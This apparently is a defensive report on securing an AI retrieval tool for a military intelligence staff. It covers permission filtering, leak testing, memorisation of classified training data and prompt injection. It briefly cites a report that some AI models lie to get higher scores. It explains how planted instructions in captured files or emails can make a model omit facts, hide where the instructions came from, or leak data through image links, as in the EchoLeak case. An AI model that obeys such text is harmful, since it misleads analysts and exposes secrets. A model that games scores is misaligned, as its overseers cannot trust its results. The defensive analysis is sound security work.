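Whether the tool filters before or after the search affects the answer, even if the model never receives a closed passage. Suppose the search program picks the ten best passages from the whole collection and then removes those the captain may not read. If eight of the ten are closed, the model must answer from the other two, without the useful open passages ranked eleventh and twelfth. The captain may also guess from the thin answer that the collection holds closed material on the subject. In Liu's tests, the share of relevant permitted items among the top five results was 30 percentage points higher with filtering first than with no permission rule, partly because forbidden items no longer took up places.

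Closed reports can still affect the order of the results. Many search programs give more weight to rare words. If a code word appears in two open reports and 200 closed ones, a shared index treats it as more common than it is in the reports the captain can read, and her results may change order. Liu acknowledges that preventing this requires separate word statistics for each audience.

Engineers could instead build a separate index for each combination of labels. In Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*, the contractor Ron Wilcom objects that separate "bins" duplicate data and lose context, and he prefers one index with a label on every passage. His approach makes sense for an organisation with hundreds of compartments, but the staff has only one, ORCHARD. Giving it a separate index is practical and limits what a mistake in the filter can expose.

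Deleting a report may also leave traces of it in the index. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Chakraborttii and colleagues in which part of the text of deleted entries remained recoverable until the index was rebuilt.

To save computing time, engineers may store answers and reuse them when someone repeats a question. If the program looks up stored answers by the question alone, the captain could receive an answer the model wrote an hour earlier for an ORCHARD analyst. The program therefore has to store each answer with its label and check that label against the next user's current permissions.

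The search program often logs in to the database with a service account that can open every report, and then applies the user's restrictions itself. Passing the user's identity to the database and having it check every record is safer, because even a faulty query then returns only what that user may read.

### Labels that creep upward

Strict labels on answers can make too much information secret. Suppose 5% of the passages retrieved for ORCHARD analysts come from the compartment. If each answer draws on ten independent passages, about 40% of these analysts' answers get the ORCHARD label (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A summary that an analyst writes from ten answers gets the label more than 99% of the time. After a few months, hardly anyone outside the compartment could read the daily summary, and analysts would be tempted to retype parts of it without the label.

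One solution is to choose the readers first. An analyst writing for country A can ask for an answer that its officers may read, and the filter then admits only passages that both she and they may read. If she needs a fact from a report the officers may not read, an official with the authority to release it has to approve the exact wording, and software shouldn't lower the answer's label just because the answer looks harmless.

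### The Army's memo on NGC2

The US Army found much more basic security problems in an early version of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, had won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing the prototype, described the problems in an internal memo on 5 September 2025.

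*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) quotes a memo about the platform: "We cannot control who sees what." Any authorized user could open all applications and data, regardless of clearance or duties. The platform also didn't log what users did, so the Army could not have used its records to find out who had read a leaked secret. A question-answering tool connected to the platform would have let every user quickly search all of its data.

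The platform also ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that the Army had to treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy could gain lasting, undetectable access. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli also warned of spillage and complained of a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

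Anduril replied that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that normal development had already addressed the concerns. A Palantir spokesperson said that no vulnerabilities had been found in the company's own platform. That may be true, but the complaint about access concerned the whole system, and a system can let every user see all its data even if its code has no bugs.

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said that the Army had quickly helped the program office and the supplier sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and mitigate them (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). In early October, Garciga told Reuters that many fixes had taken only days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

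The Army seems to have taken longer to control what each user can see. GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* quotes Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, at a conference that autumn. He described access control based on user attributes and labelled data as something the Army still wanted to achieve.

The Army has since reported progress mainly on the applications. In *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), the Army's transcript of a November press briefing, the official in charge of NGC2 said that approving a new application took days, down from nearly a year. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that by August every application went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use. It also reports that in recent tests, monitoring software detected unusual behavior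 in one application and automatically quarantined it. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reports that the platform then had more than 40 applications and that the Army had chosen Anduril to lead work on the data layer its divisions will share.

All of these assurances come from the Army and its suppliers. They don't make clear whether NGC2 now limits each user to the data their clearance and duties allow, or whether it logs what people read. However, the memo was about a prototype only months into its contract, and security reviews exist to find such problems early.

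### Harmless facts that add up to a secret

The rule for labelling answers is based on the assumption that a combination of passages is no more secret than its most secret part, but passages can reveal more together than separately, a risk known as aggregation. Suppose four open reports each mention a different detail about the same unnamed source in a ministry with 2,000 officials: he attended a certain meeting, travelled to the coast in May, studied abroad and has a brother in the army. If each detail fits one official in ten and the details are independent, each leaves about 200 candidates. There is about an 82% chance that no other official fits all four, in which case the reports together identify him.

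A filter that checks one passage at a time can't detect this. The captain is allowed to read all four reports, so the filter lets them through, and the answer gets an open label because each report has one. Even if she isn't looking for the source and only asks for a summary of what the staff knows about the ministry, the model may put the four details in the same paragraph.

Nobody can review every combination of reports in advance, because 200,000 reports form 20 billion pairs and more than a quadrillion groups of three. Staff can write rules for the combinations they foresee. For example, the location of one air-defence battery could be Confidential, while a list of more than five could be Secret. Software could then count the batteries in each answer. It would also have to count across questions, since a user could ask about one battery at a time, and two users could pool their answers.

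A second model could check each answer for secrets that a reader might infer from it. But it would need access to the secrets to check whether an inference is correct, and if it blocked only correct inferences, a user could tell from a blocked answer that she was close to a secret. Such a model would be better used in testing. The staff could also give a few analysts accounts with limited access and a week to find out something they aren't supposed to know. If the analysts succeed, the staff can use the log of their questions to identify which reports need a stricter label.

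### Measured leak rates

The table compares results for different designs. *Securing the Agent* (2026) covers systems where several organisations share one document collection. The results of Namboothiri and of Budigi and Sirigiri come from the review by Liu and colleagues. A "context" is everything a model receives for one answer.

| Design | Event counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No permission check (*Securing the Agent*) | A test question brings out another organisation's data | 98–100% of questions |
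| No permission check (Liu) | A forbidden item enters the context | 82% of contexts |
| Search first, check afterwards (Namboothiri) | The search exposes unauthorized text to the system | 86.1% of queries |
| Check by the database itself (Budigi and Sirigiri) | Data crosses from one organisation to another | None in 1,000 queries, down from 0.2% |
| Check before ranking (Liu) | A forbidden item enters the context | None in 200,000 contexts |
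| Model told to keep a four-digit number secret (Fairoze and colleagues) | Software reconstructs the whole number | Up to 82% of numbers |

The percentages measure different events, so they can't be used as a ranking. For example, a forbidden passage in the context doesn't always appear in the answer. But the pattern supports checking permissions early, which also makes sense in theory.

Liu's finding of zero leaks is stronger evidence than the database result. A system that leaked in 0.2% of cases would get through 1,000 queries without a leak about 14% of the time, so the database result could be partly luck. Liu's result rests on many more cases and on a fixed rule that excludes forbidden items. However, Liu's conversations were simulated and correctly labeled, and a real headquarters can't count on correct labels.

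Liu and colleagues are sceptical of the wider research. They reviewed 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems, and 108 of these reported that the defence worked. Only 21 mainly measured whether protected content leaked, and only 11 let an attacker ask several questions and learn from the replies. In nearly all of them, the researchers tested their own defence.

### From a clean test to daily use

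Suppose a large headquarters asks the tool 50,000 questions a day. Testers make 3,000 independent attempts to extract closed information, and all of them fail. By the rule of three, the leak rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 50 leaks a day, although the real number may well be zero. If only 2% of everyday questions touch closed reports, the upper limit falls to one leak a day. To reach that limit without relying on the 2% figure, testers would need 150,000 attempts without a leak.

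An assistant can also pass a leak test because its search fails to find the secret. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal memory assistants, found that assistants withheld secrets because they lacked the relevant facts, not because they applied a permission. In the one system whose searches the researchers could check, the record containing the secret was missing from the top ten results for 77% of the questions. If searches missed the secret at the same rate in the 3,000 attempts, only about 700 would have tested the permissions, and the upper limit on leaks would rise from 50 a day to more than 200.

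Testers can avoid this mistake by asking each question twice, once from an account that may read the closed report and once from an account that may not. They count the attempt only if the first account gets the fact. They should also allow follow-up questions and count the whole conversation as one attempt.

The staff can check the filter on every real question by running a separate program that compares each passage the model received with the user's permissions. At 50,000 questions a day and ten passages per question, the program makes 500,000 comparisons, which is little work for a computer. It should get the permissions directly from the personnel directory, because if it reused the filter's code, it would repeat the filter's mistakes. This check would find a faulty filter, often on the first day, but it would not find a report with the wrong label.

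### The Pentagon's AI classification pilot

The Pentagon now wants AI to help with classification. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports on a memo that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg issued on 5 October 2026. The department is to begin a small trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools developed by the Air Force, within six months. If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. These decisions establish that a type of information is secret in the first place, and only specially designated officials have been allowed to make them. It is unclear from the reported wording whether ACME would only record these decisions or also make them. The Pentagon did not immediately say which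 AI models it would use.

The present classification system has serious faults. In August, a notice to industry described hundreds of officials with authority to classify information, old software, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Over-classification can also lead to deaths. If the report on the mined bridge had included a short warning in a separate paragraph that allies could read, the tool could have passed the warning to them.

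Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabelling but could also misclassify information faster. He warned that an enemy might obtain shared information through an ally with weaker security, and that faster declassification would give the enemy more pieces of information to combine.

If the software labeled one page in 1,000 too low, 140,000 pages of the backlog would be open to people who shouldn't read them. The trial should therefore report these errors separately from labels that are too high. Reviewers should also look at errors by subject, because a single program, unlike hundreds of officials, may make the same mistake on every page about a certain radar. A search tool would then return all of those pages to anyone who asked about that radar.

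For its own reports, the staff could let software raise a label immediately but require a person to approve any proposal to lower one.

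## Handling documents that contain hostile instructions

The permission check limits which reports the model may read for each user, but it can't stop text in those reports from influencing what the model does. Suppose soldiers capture a laptop and the intelligence staff imports its files so that analysts can search them. One file is an ordinary supply list with an added instruction for any AI system to leave a certain fuel depot out of its answers. An analyst who asks about enemy depots may then get a list without that depot.

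Prompt injection means placing text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. It differs from data poisoning, which alters the model during training, and from a false report, which misleads through the facts it claims. Intelligence staffs are unusually exposed because their job includes reading what the enemy writes. An enemy who expects some documents to be captured can plant instructions in them beforehand.

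### Why models follow text they should only read

Websites had a similar problem, called SQL injection. An attacker would type a command into a form field meant for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the site's own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text.

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025, that nothing in a language model's calculation separates instructions from data. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and predicts the next token from the whole sequence.

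Developers can train a model to give their instructions priority, but this only makes it less likely to follow instructions in a document. Ignoring all text that resembles an instruction would also make the tool less useful. If a report contains the sentence "Disregard our report of 3 May", the staff wants the model to disregard the earlier report.

Microsoft (2025) notes that even a plain text file can carry hostile instructions, as can images, audio and video, and that attackers can make the text invisible to human readers. An analyst who looks through a captured document before importing it may therefore see nothing wrong.

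### Skewed advice and outward channels

An injection can change what the tool tells its users. Microsoft lists altered summaries and biased outputs among the effects, and Yorkman and Reith warn in *Cybersecurity Challenges and Mitigations for LLMs in DoD Applications* that enemies could use manipulated prompts to produce convincing but false intelligence reports. If an injection made the tool leave a depot out of an answer, the omission would be hard to notice, because no data leaves the network and every remaining sentence may be true.

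To steal information, an attacker also needs a channel, somewhere the tool can write to and the attacker can observe. The table shows how the channels Microsoft describes apply to the staff's network.

| Channel | How data gets out | On the staff's Secret network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image in an answer | The user's software automatically requests the image from an address that contains the data | The request can't reach an outside server |
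| Link in an answer | The user clicks on an address that contains the data | The same |
| Tool that writes or sends | The model puts the data in a message or file | People inside the headquarters who aren't cleared for the data may read it |
| Covert signal | An observer sees whether the tool did something, which conveys one yes or no | Twenty such signals could convey a six-digit grid reference |

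The staff's current tool answers only the person who asked and reads only what that person is allowed to read. A hostile document therefore has few ways to cause a disclosure, unless someone copies the answer into a message for a less classified network. If the tool becomes an agent that can post to shared logs and send messages, a hostile document will have many more ways to cause one.

### EchoLeak

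In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose a company's internal data. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails and files, much like the staff's tool. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), named after the flaw, traces the path of the attack.

In one attack on Microsoft's Copilot, an outsider emails an employee instructions worded like a normal business request, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets them through. When the employee asks Copilot a question, its search picks up the email together with internal documents. Copilot follows the instructions and writes confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software tries to load the image, which sends the details out with the request. Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links, but it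 didn't recognise every way of writing one. The software also accepted images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would pass requests on to other sites.

The employee didn't have to click on anything. The email contained an instruction to Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer didn't show where the instructions came from. Copilot accessed only documents the employee was allowed to read, so a perfect permission check would not have stopped the attack.

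Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers by May 2025, and the public learned of it in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. These changes make it harder for hostile text to get in and for data to get out, but they don't enable the underlying model to tell instructions from data.

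A related flaw, ShadowLeak, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025, affected ChatGPT's research agent when users connected it to their mailboxes. The outgoing request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have shown up in monitoring of the user's computer or company systems. The staff should therefore monitor the servers that run the model and its tools, as well as the analysts' machines.

### Defences that lower the odds

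Microsoft distinguishes between probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Training a model to resist injections is a probabilistic defence. So is "spotlighting", in which software marks outside text, for example by putting a special character between the words, and adds an instruction to the model not to obey the marked text.

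A second model can filter incoming text and block what looks like an injection, but this defence is probabilistic too. Lists of forbidden phrases work badly because an attacker can always find another wording, as both David C and Yorkman and Reith point out. Trained filters do better. VentureBeat reports that Meta's combination of a filter and a program that audits the agent's behaviour cut the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark, from 17.6% to 1.75%.

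A tenfold reduction is worthwhile, but if the same rate held for captured documents, an enemy who planted 100 of them could still expect one or two to succeed. The staff can't simply discard the documents the filter blocks, because a document that someone has put hostile instructions in may be of interest. A person can read those documents without using the model.

### Designs that limit the damage

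David C recommends relying mainly on safeguards outside the model. He passes on a rule, from a discussion among developers, that when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to what that party would have. A model that reads an enemy's document would then have no privileges, so it could summarise the document for the analyst but not search the staff's reports or send anything. The rule is easy to enforce, but it rules out one of the most useful tasks, comparing a captured document with what the staff already knows.

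Removing the channels that can carry data out is less burdensome. The staff's display software can show answers as plain text, without images or clickable links, and the search program's account can have read-only access. Removing these channels would have stopped EchoLeak at its last step, even if the attacker had completely compromised the model.

If a tool has to send messages, a person can approve each one. In Outlook, for example, Microsoft's Copilot drafts an email, but the user has to send it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues, whose own design is described below, warn that frequent requests lead to "confirmation fatigue" and that attackers can persuade people to approve. Approval works best when requests are rare and the screen shows the exact text and every recipient. Even then, an approver won't notice a secret that the model has encoded in its choice of words.

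### FIDES, step by step

Another approach is to track where each piece of text came from and let ordinary software decide what the model may do with it. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents another, Microsoft's FIDES.

The paper's example is an assistant that reads emails and creates a calendar entry if someone asks for a meeting. The steps would be the same if an analyst asked the staff's agent to read the three newest captured documents and, if any mentions a planned attack, enter the place and time in the duty log.

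1. The planner, a language model that can request tools, reads the analyst's request, which counts as trusted, and asks for the three documents.
2. The program around the planner fetches them. Because their label is "untrusted", it stores the text and gives the planner only a name for it, such as DOC-1.
3. The planner asks a second model whether DOC-1 mentions a planned attack. This model has no tools, and software restricts its output to "yes" or "no".
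4. If the answer is "yes", the planner asks the second model to fill in a form with the place and time. The program stores the form as FORM-1, again without showing it to the planner.
5. The planner requests a log entry containing FORM-1. The program checks the labels and makes the entry only if the request satisfies the rules.

A hostile sentence in the documents reaches only the second model, which can't act on it beyond giving a wrong answer.

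Every piece of data has two labels, one for trust and one for who may read it. Text made from several sources is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and FIDES combines the reader labels in the same way as the staff's tool does. The program then applies two rules. The decision to use the tool must come from trusted text, and

readers(channel) ⊆ readers(data)

must hold, which means that everyone who can see the log may also see what goes into it. Applied strictly, the trust rule would stop the agent after step 3, because the "yes" comes from an untrusted document. FIDES allows an exception for such short answers, since an attacker can't fit a new instruction into one yes or no.

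Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model. Without protection, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the label checks on, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The table shows the percentage of tasks each completed when not under attack.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
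| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75 | 37 | 59 |
| Travel | 70 | 73 | 41 |
| Banking | 99 | 38 | 53 |
| Team chat | 93 | 20 | 48 |
| Average | 84 | 42 | 50 |

FIDES therefore completed only half of the tasks, against 84% for the unprotected agent. Costa and colleagues call this loss "modest" and mention a drop of only 6.3%, but that figure comes from a stronger model, o1, with the label checks switched off. With o1 and the checks on, FIDES did much better on travel tasks, completing 68%, and beat the ordinary agent with checks by 16 points on average. Current models are probably better still at working with text they can't see, but FIDES will still be unable to do tasks that consist of following instructions in an untrusted file. Each question to the second model also adds time and computing, which Costa and colleagues did not try to minimise.

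### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues prove mathematically that label checks like these can prevent data from flowing directly into a channel whose readers may not see it, however the hostile instructions are worded. The guarantee does not cover what an observer can infer from the agent's actions. For example, someone who sees only that the duty log has a new entry learns that a document mentioned an attack. Preventing such inferences would bar the agent from using almost any outward tool after it reads something secret, which the researchers consider too restrictive.

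The guarantee doesn't make the answers true either. A hostile document can still get the second model to answer "no", and the duty officer then doesn't hear about the attack. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could cause an empty summary. Their count of successful attacks also excludes those that changed the text without changing the agent's actions or disclosing anything. That makes sense for an office assistant, but someone attacking an intelligence staff may only want to change the text.

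The labels also have to be correct. The researchers labelled as untrusted every kind of field that the benchmark's attacks used. A headquarters can't do this because it doesn't know where the next attack will come from. A report by a staff analyst would normally count as trusted, but it may quote an intercepted message in full. The quotation needs its own label, or any hostile text in it will reach the planner labelled as trusted. The tested version also left out step 3's restriction to short answers, so the benchmark results don't show how well that restriction works.

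Skewed advice needs a different safeguard. The tool could answer each question twice, once from the staff's own reports and once with captured and public documents added, and show the analyst both answers. If a depot appears in the first answer but not the second, the analyst will look for the reason. Answering twice doubles the computing and doesn't help when the only information comes from captured documents.

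### Success rates in 2026

Developers now publish how often injections succeed, and the rates have fallen quickly for the best models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), gives benchmark results for several companies' models. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks.

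In late 2026 Gray Swan launched its own public comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the results. The two sets of tests may differ, so the table lists them separately.

| Model | Source | Attacks succeeding on one attempt | Within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
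| Claude Opus 5 | System card | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | System card | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | System card | | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | System card | | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Tracker | | 2.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Tracker | | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Tracker | | 94.3% |

The tracker found open-weight models generally more vulnerable than closed ones. A headquarters that hosts its own model usually has to pick an open-weight one, so it has to rely more on the design of the system around the model.

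Attack success rates also depend on the model's task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. For the previous version, Opus 4.5, VentureBeat reports a 63% success rate after 100 attempts in coding and no successes in computer use. If the measurements are comparable, the weakness can shift to a different task in a new version, so staff have to repeat the test after every update. None of these figures comes from a tool that reads intelligence reports.

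### Letting the attacker adapt

Suppose a filter stops 990 of the 1,000 attacks on a list, and the ten that get through all use versions of one technique. The filter's measured failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who discovers that technique will use nothing else and will succeed nearly every time. A fixed list therefore measures how well a defence handles known attacks. The researchers who discovered EchoLeak, by contrast, got past each of Microsoft's safeguards in turn until the whole attack worked.

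Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a long list of attacks may be the same attack repeated, and reports that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack. The agents may have learned to recognise familiar wording and treat everything else as safe. Testers should therefore count different methods of attack, not messages.

An enemy can't see how the staff's tool responds on an isolated network, which makes it harder to refine an attack. But anyone can download an open-weight model, or rent a commercial one, and practise on it for months before planting a document. A realistic test has to give the attackers the same chance to practise. Microsoft has run a public contest of this kind, in which more than 800 participants submitted over 370,000 prompts to attack a set of defences.

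To test the staff's tool, a red team could work with a complete copy of it, including the filter and the rules for marking text. The team would pursue 59 separate goals, such as hiding a depot or copying a planted code word into a shared log. It would get 50 attempts at each goal and see every answer and every filter decision. Testers would count a goal as reached if any attempt succeeded, because an enemy needs only one success. If the red team reaches none of the 59 goals, and they are a fair sample, the staff can be 95% confident that this team would reach fewer than 5% of such goals with the same effort. Any success should lead to a repair and a new round of testing in which the red team knows about the repair.

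For a design like FIDES, attackers should target the labels as well as the model. They could try to get a hostile document imported as trusted, or look for a tool whose output nobody labeled.

### Whether anyone can solve it

In the NCSC article, David C argues that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He compares a model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He concludes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, and Microsoft advises customers to assume that injections are inevitable and design systems to contain them.

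The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the most optimistic reading of recent results. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's own software. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, and the result covers only one kind of task. The rapid fall in attack success rates suggests the problem isn't hopeless, but it is also consistent with David C's view that defences will reduce the risk without removing it.

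Designs like FIDES are a better reason for optimism. They rule out certain consequences even if an attacker fools the model, which is also the approach David C recommends. So the dispute is largely about what "solved" means. If the labels are right, software can guarantee that a captured document never causes a secret to flow directly into a forbidden channel, but nobody has a comparable guarantee that the document won't distort a summary.

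Security agencies remain especially cautious about agents. Agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, including the NSA, co-wrote the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), according to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance*. The 2026 guidance warns that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, including prompt injection. It recommends using agents "only" for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never giving them broad access to sensitive data. Less than two months after its release, the Pentagon unveiled Agent Network, whose agents work with intelligence data.

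## Training a model on classified data

The intelligence staff's tool reads reports but is not trained on them. The staff could instead train the model on all 200,000 reports, so that it can answer questions without retrieving them. However, a permission filter would not protect secrets the model had learned this way, because it works by withholding passages and can't remove information stored in the model's weights.

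### Reading reports or learning from them

Retrieval is easier to control than training. The staff can add or withdraw reports without changing the model, answers can include citations, and users get only what their permissions allow. Brian Raymond, who heads the data company Unstructured, makes the point about permissions in The News' *Can AI protect classified data?*. He has a commercial interest in retrieval, but he is right about permissions.

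Training helps when the answer isn't in any particular report. A model can't learn what a normal week at a railway yard looks like from ten passages, but it might from thousands of reports. Image detectors often need training in any case, because a program can usually recognise a new type of radar only after training on pictures of it, and all of those pictures may be classified. In the same article, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, calls the dilemma a catch-22, because too much data endangers security and too little makes the tools less useful.

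Training also makes it harder for the staff to switch models. They can use the same collection of reports with any model, but they can't use weights trained for one company's model in another's. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that about 90% of the move away from Anthropic was complete by 10 September. Michael added that the leading model changes every month, maybe every week. If the department had trained Anthropic's Claude on classified data, it would have had to repeat the training for each replacement.

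### The Pentagon's plan of March 2026

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises the report, which cites a US defence official and gives OpenAI and xAI as examples of possible participants. Until then, generative models had read classified data but had not been trained on it. Earlier training contracts covered older computer vision models and commercially available data.

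Engineers would train a copy of a model on the classified data in accredited data centres. The Defense Department would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The contracts would have to specify who owns the trained weights, because owning the data doesn't settle that. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* suggests that such models could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past ones the public never heard of.

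The Pentagon wants to try training models on unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images. These trials could show whether the training makes the models more useful. They would show little about how much secret text a model might later repeat, unless the evaluators also train it on documents written to test this. No results seem to be public.

The main danger is that users with different clearances would share one model. At the staff's headquarters, an analyst in the ORCHARD compartment and a captain from an allied country would query the same model. Telling it to keep ORCHARD material from the captain would be unreliable, since models often leak secrets they are given in their instructions.

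### How a model comes to repeat its training text

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. Each time a passage appears, the training software adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. For most passages, this only improves the model's general command of the language. But if a passage appears often enough, the model may reproduce all of it when someone supplies the beginning.

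The probability that a model produces a particular passage is the product of the probabilities it gives each token. If the model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 50%, the passage appears about once in a million billion attempts. At 90% per token, it appears about once in 194 attempts, and at 99%, in about six out of ten.

According to research reviewed in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), repetition in the training data is one of the strongest influences on memorisation. Larger models memorise more, and longer prompts extract more of what they memorised. Someone who already has the first page of a secret report can therefore extract more of it than someone who only knows its subject.

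Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested what affects memorisation by inserting biographies, book passages and other texts at random into training data, each between zero and 256 times. Their models had one or eight billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Memorisation depended on how often a text occurred relative to the size of the collection. The models memorised a password that appeared once in the smaller collection better than one that appeared once in the larger collection. Models could also forget sensitive text that came early in training if it didn't appear again.

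Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger collection and placing it early in training. The staff would do the opposite if it took a finished commercial model and trained it further on its own reports, which is known as fine-tuning. At 1,000 tokens per report, the collection has only 200 million tokens, and the model would be trained on them last. Memorisation works somewhat differently in fine-tuning, so the staff can't work out from the *Hubble* results how much its model would retain.

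Intelligence reports repeat the same facts. A fact from one agent's report may reappear in the daily summary, the weekly assessment and a commander's briefing. Software can delete exact copies before training, but it will miss a fact that each author has worded differently.

### How much models memorise

The usual test gives a model the beginning of a training passage and checks whether its most likely continuation matches the original exactly. This misses near copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how likely OLMo 2 32B was to produce each continuation. Of the Wikipedia passages tested, 1.42% were extractable word for word and 2.57% with small changes allowed. Finding near copies with this method takes about as much computing as generating 20 ordinary answers, while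 random sampling can require 100,000 answers.

A model can also continue a passage correctly by guessing. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared the same model's continuations of Wikipedia passages from its training data with its continuations of similar passages from after its training cutoff. The model correctly continued about 7.5% of the training passages for ten tokens, and about 1.8% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictable text. For continuations of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so a long match is much better evidence of memorisation.

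The amount memorised varies enormously between texts. In the model Llama 3.1 70B, the same researchers found evidence of memorisation for 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but for almost none of another book, *Killer Instinct*. Much of the memorised text is also hard to extract. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports, however, that researchers extracted two entire novels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost word for word. They tested 14 books on four commercial models, and in most cases the output soon diverged from the original.

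Few reports in the staff's files are repeated as often as a bestseller, so a model is less likely to copy them word for word. But these studies measure copied wording, and an intelligence staff has to protect facts. An answer telling the captain that "the northern bridge is mined" discloses the secret even if no report contains that sentence.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can depend on any single record. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Take two collections, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a certain record and the other doesn't. A training method M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

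Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε makes it harder to tell from the finished model whether a particular record was in the training data. The term δ allows for a small chance that the limit set by ε fails.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that the staff trained its model on a certain report. If we ignore δ, whatever the observer learns from the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 2, the factor is 7.39, so the odds rise to at most 7.39 to 99, a probability of about 7%.

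However, the limit applies to one record at a time. If a fact appears in ten records, removing it means removing all ten, and the factor rises from e² to e²⁰.

| Records containing the fact, at ε = 2 | Largest factor | A suspicion of 1% can rise to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 2 | 55 | 36% |
| 3 | 403 | 80% |
| 10 | 485 million | over 99.9999% |

When a fact appears in ten records, the factor of e²⁰ is too large to give any mathematical guarantee against a leak, though the fact may still not leak. The staff could treat all reports about one source as a single record, but someone would first have to find them all, and training would need more noise to hide them.

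### VaultGemma

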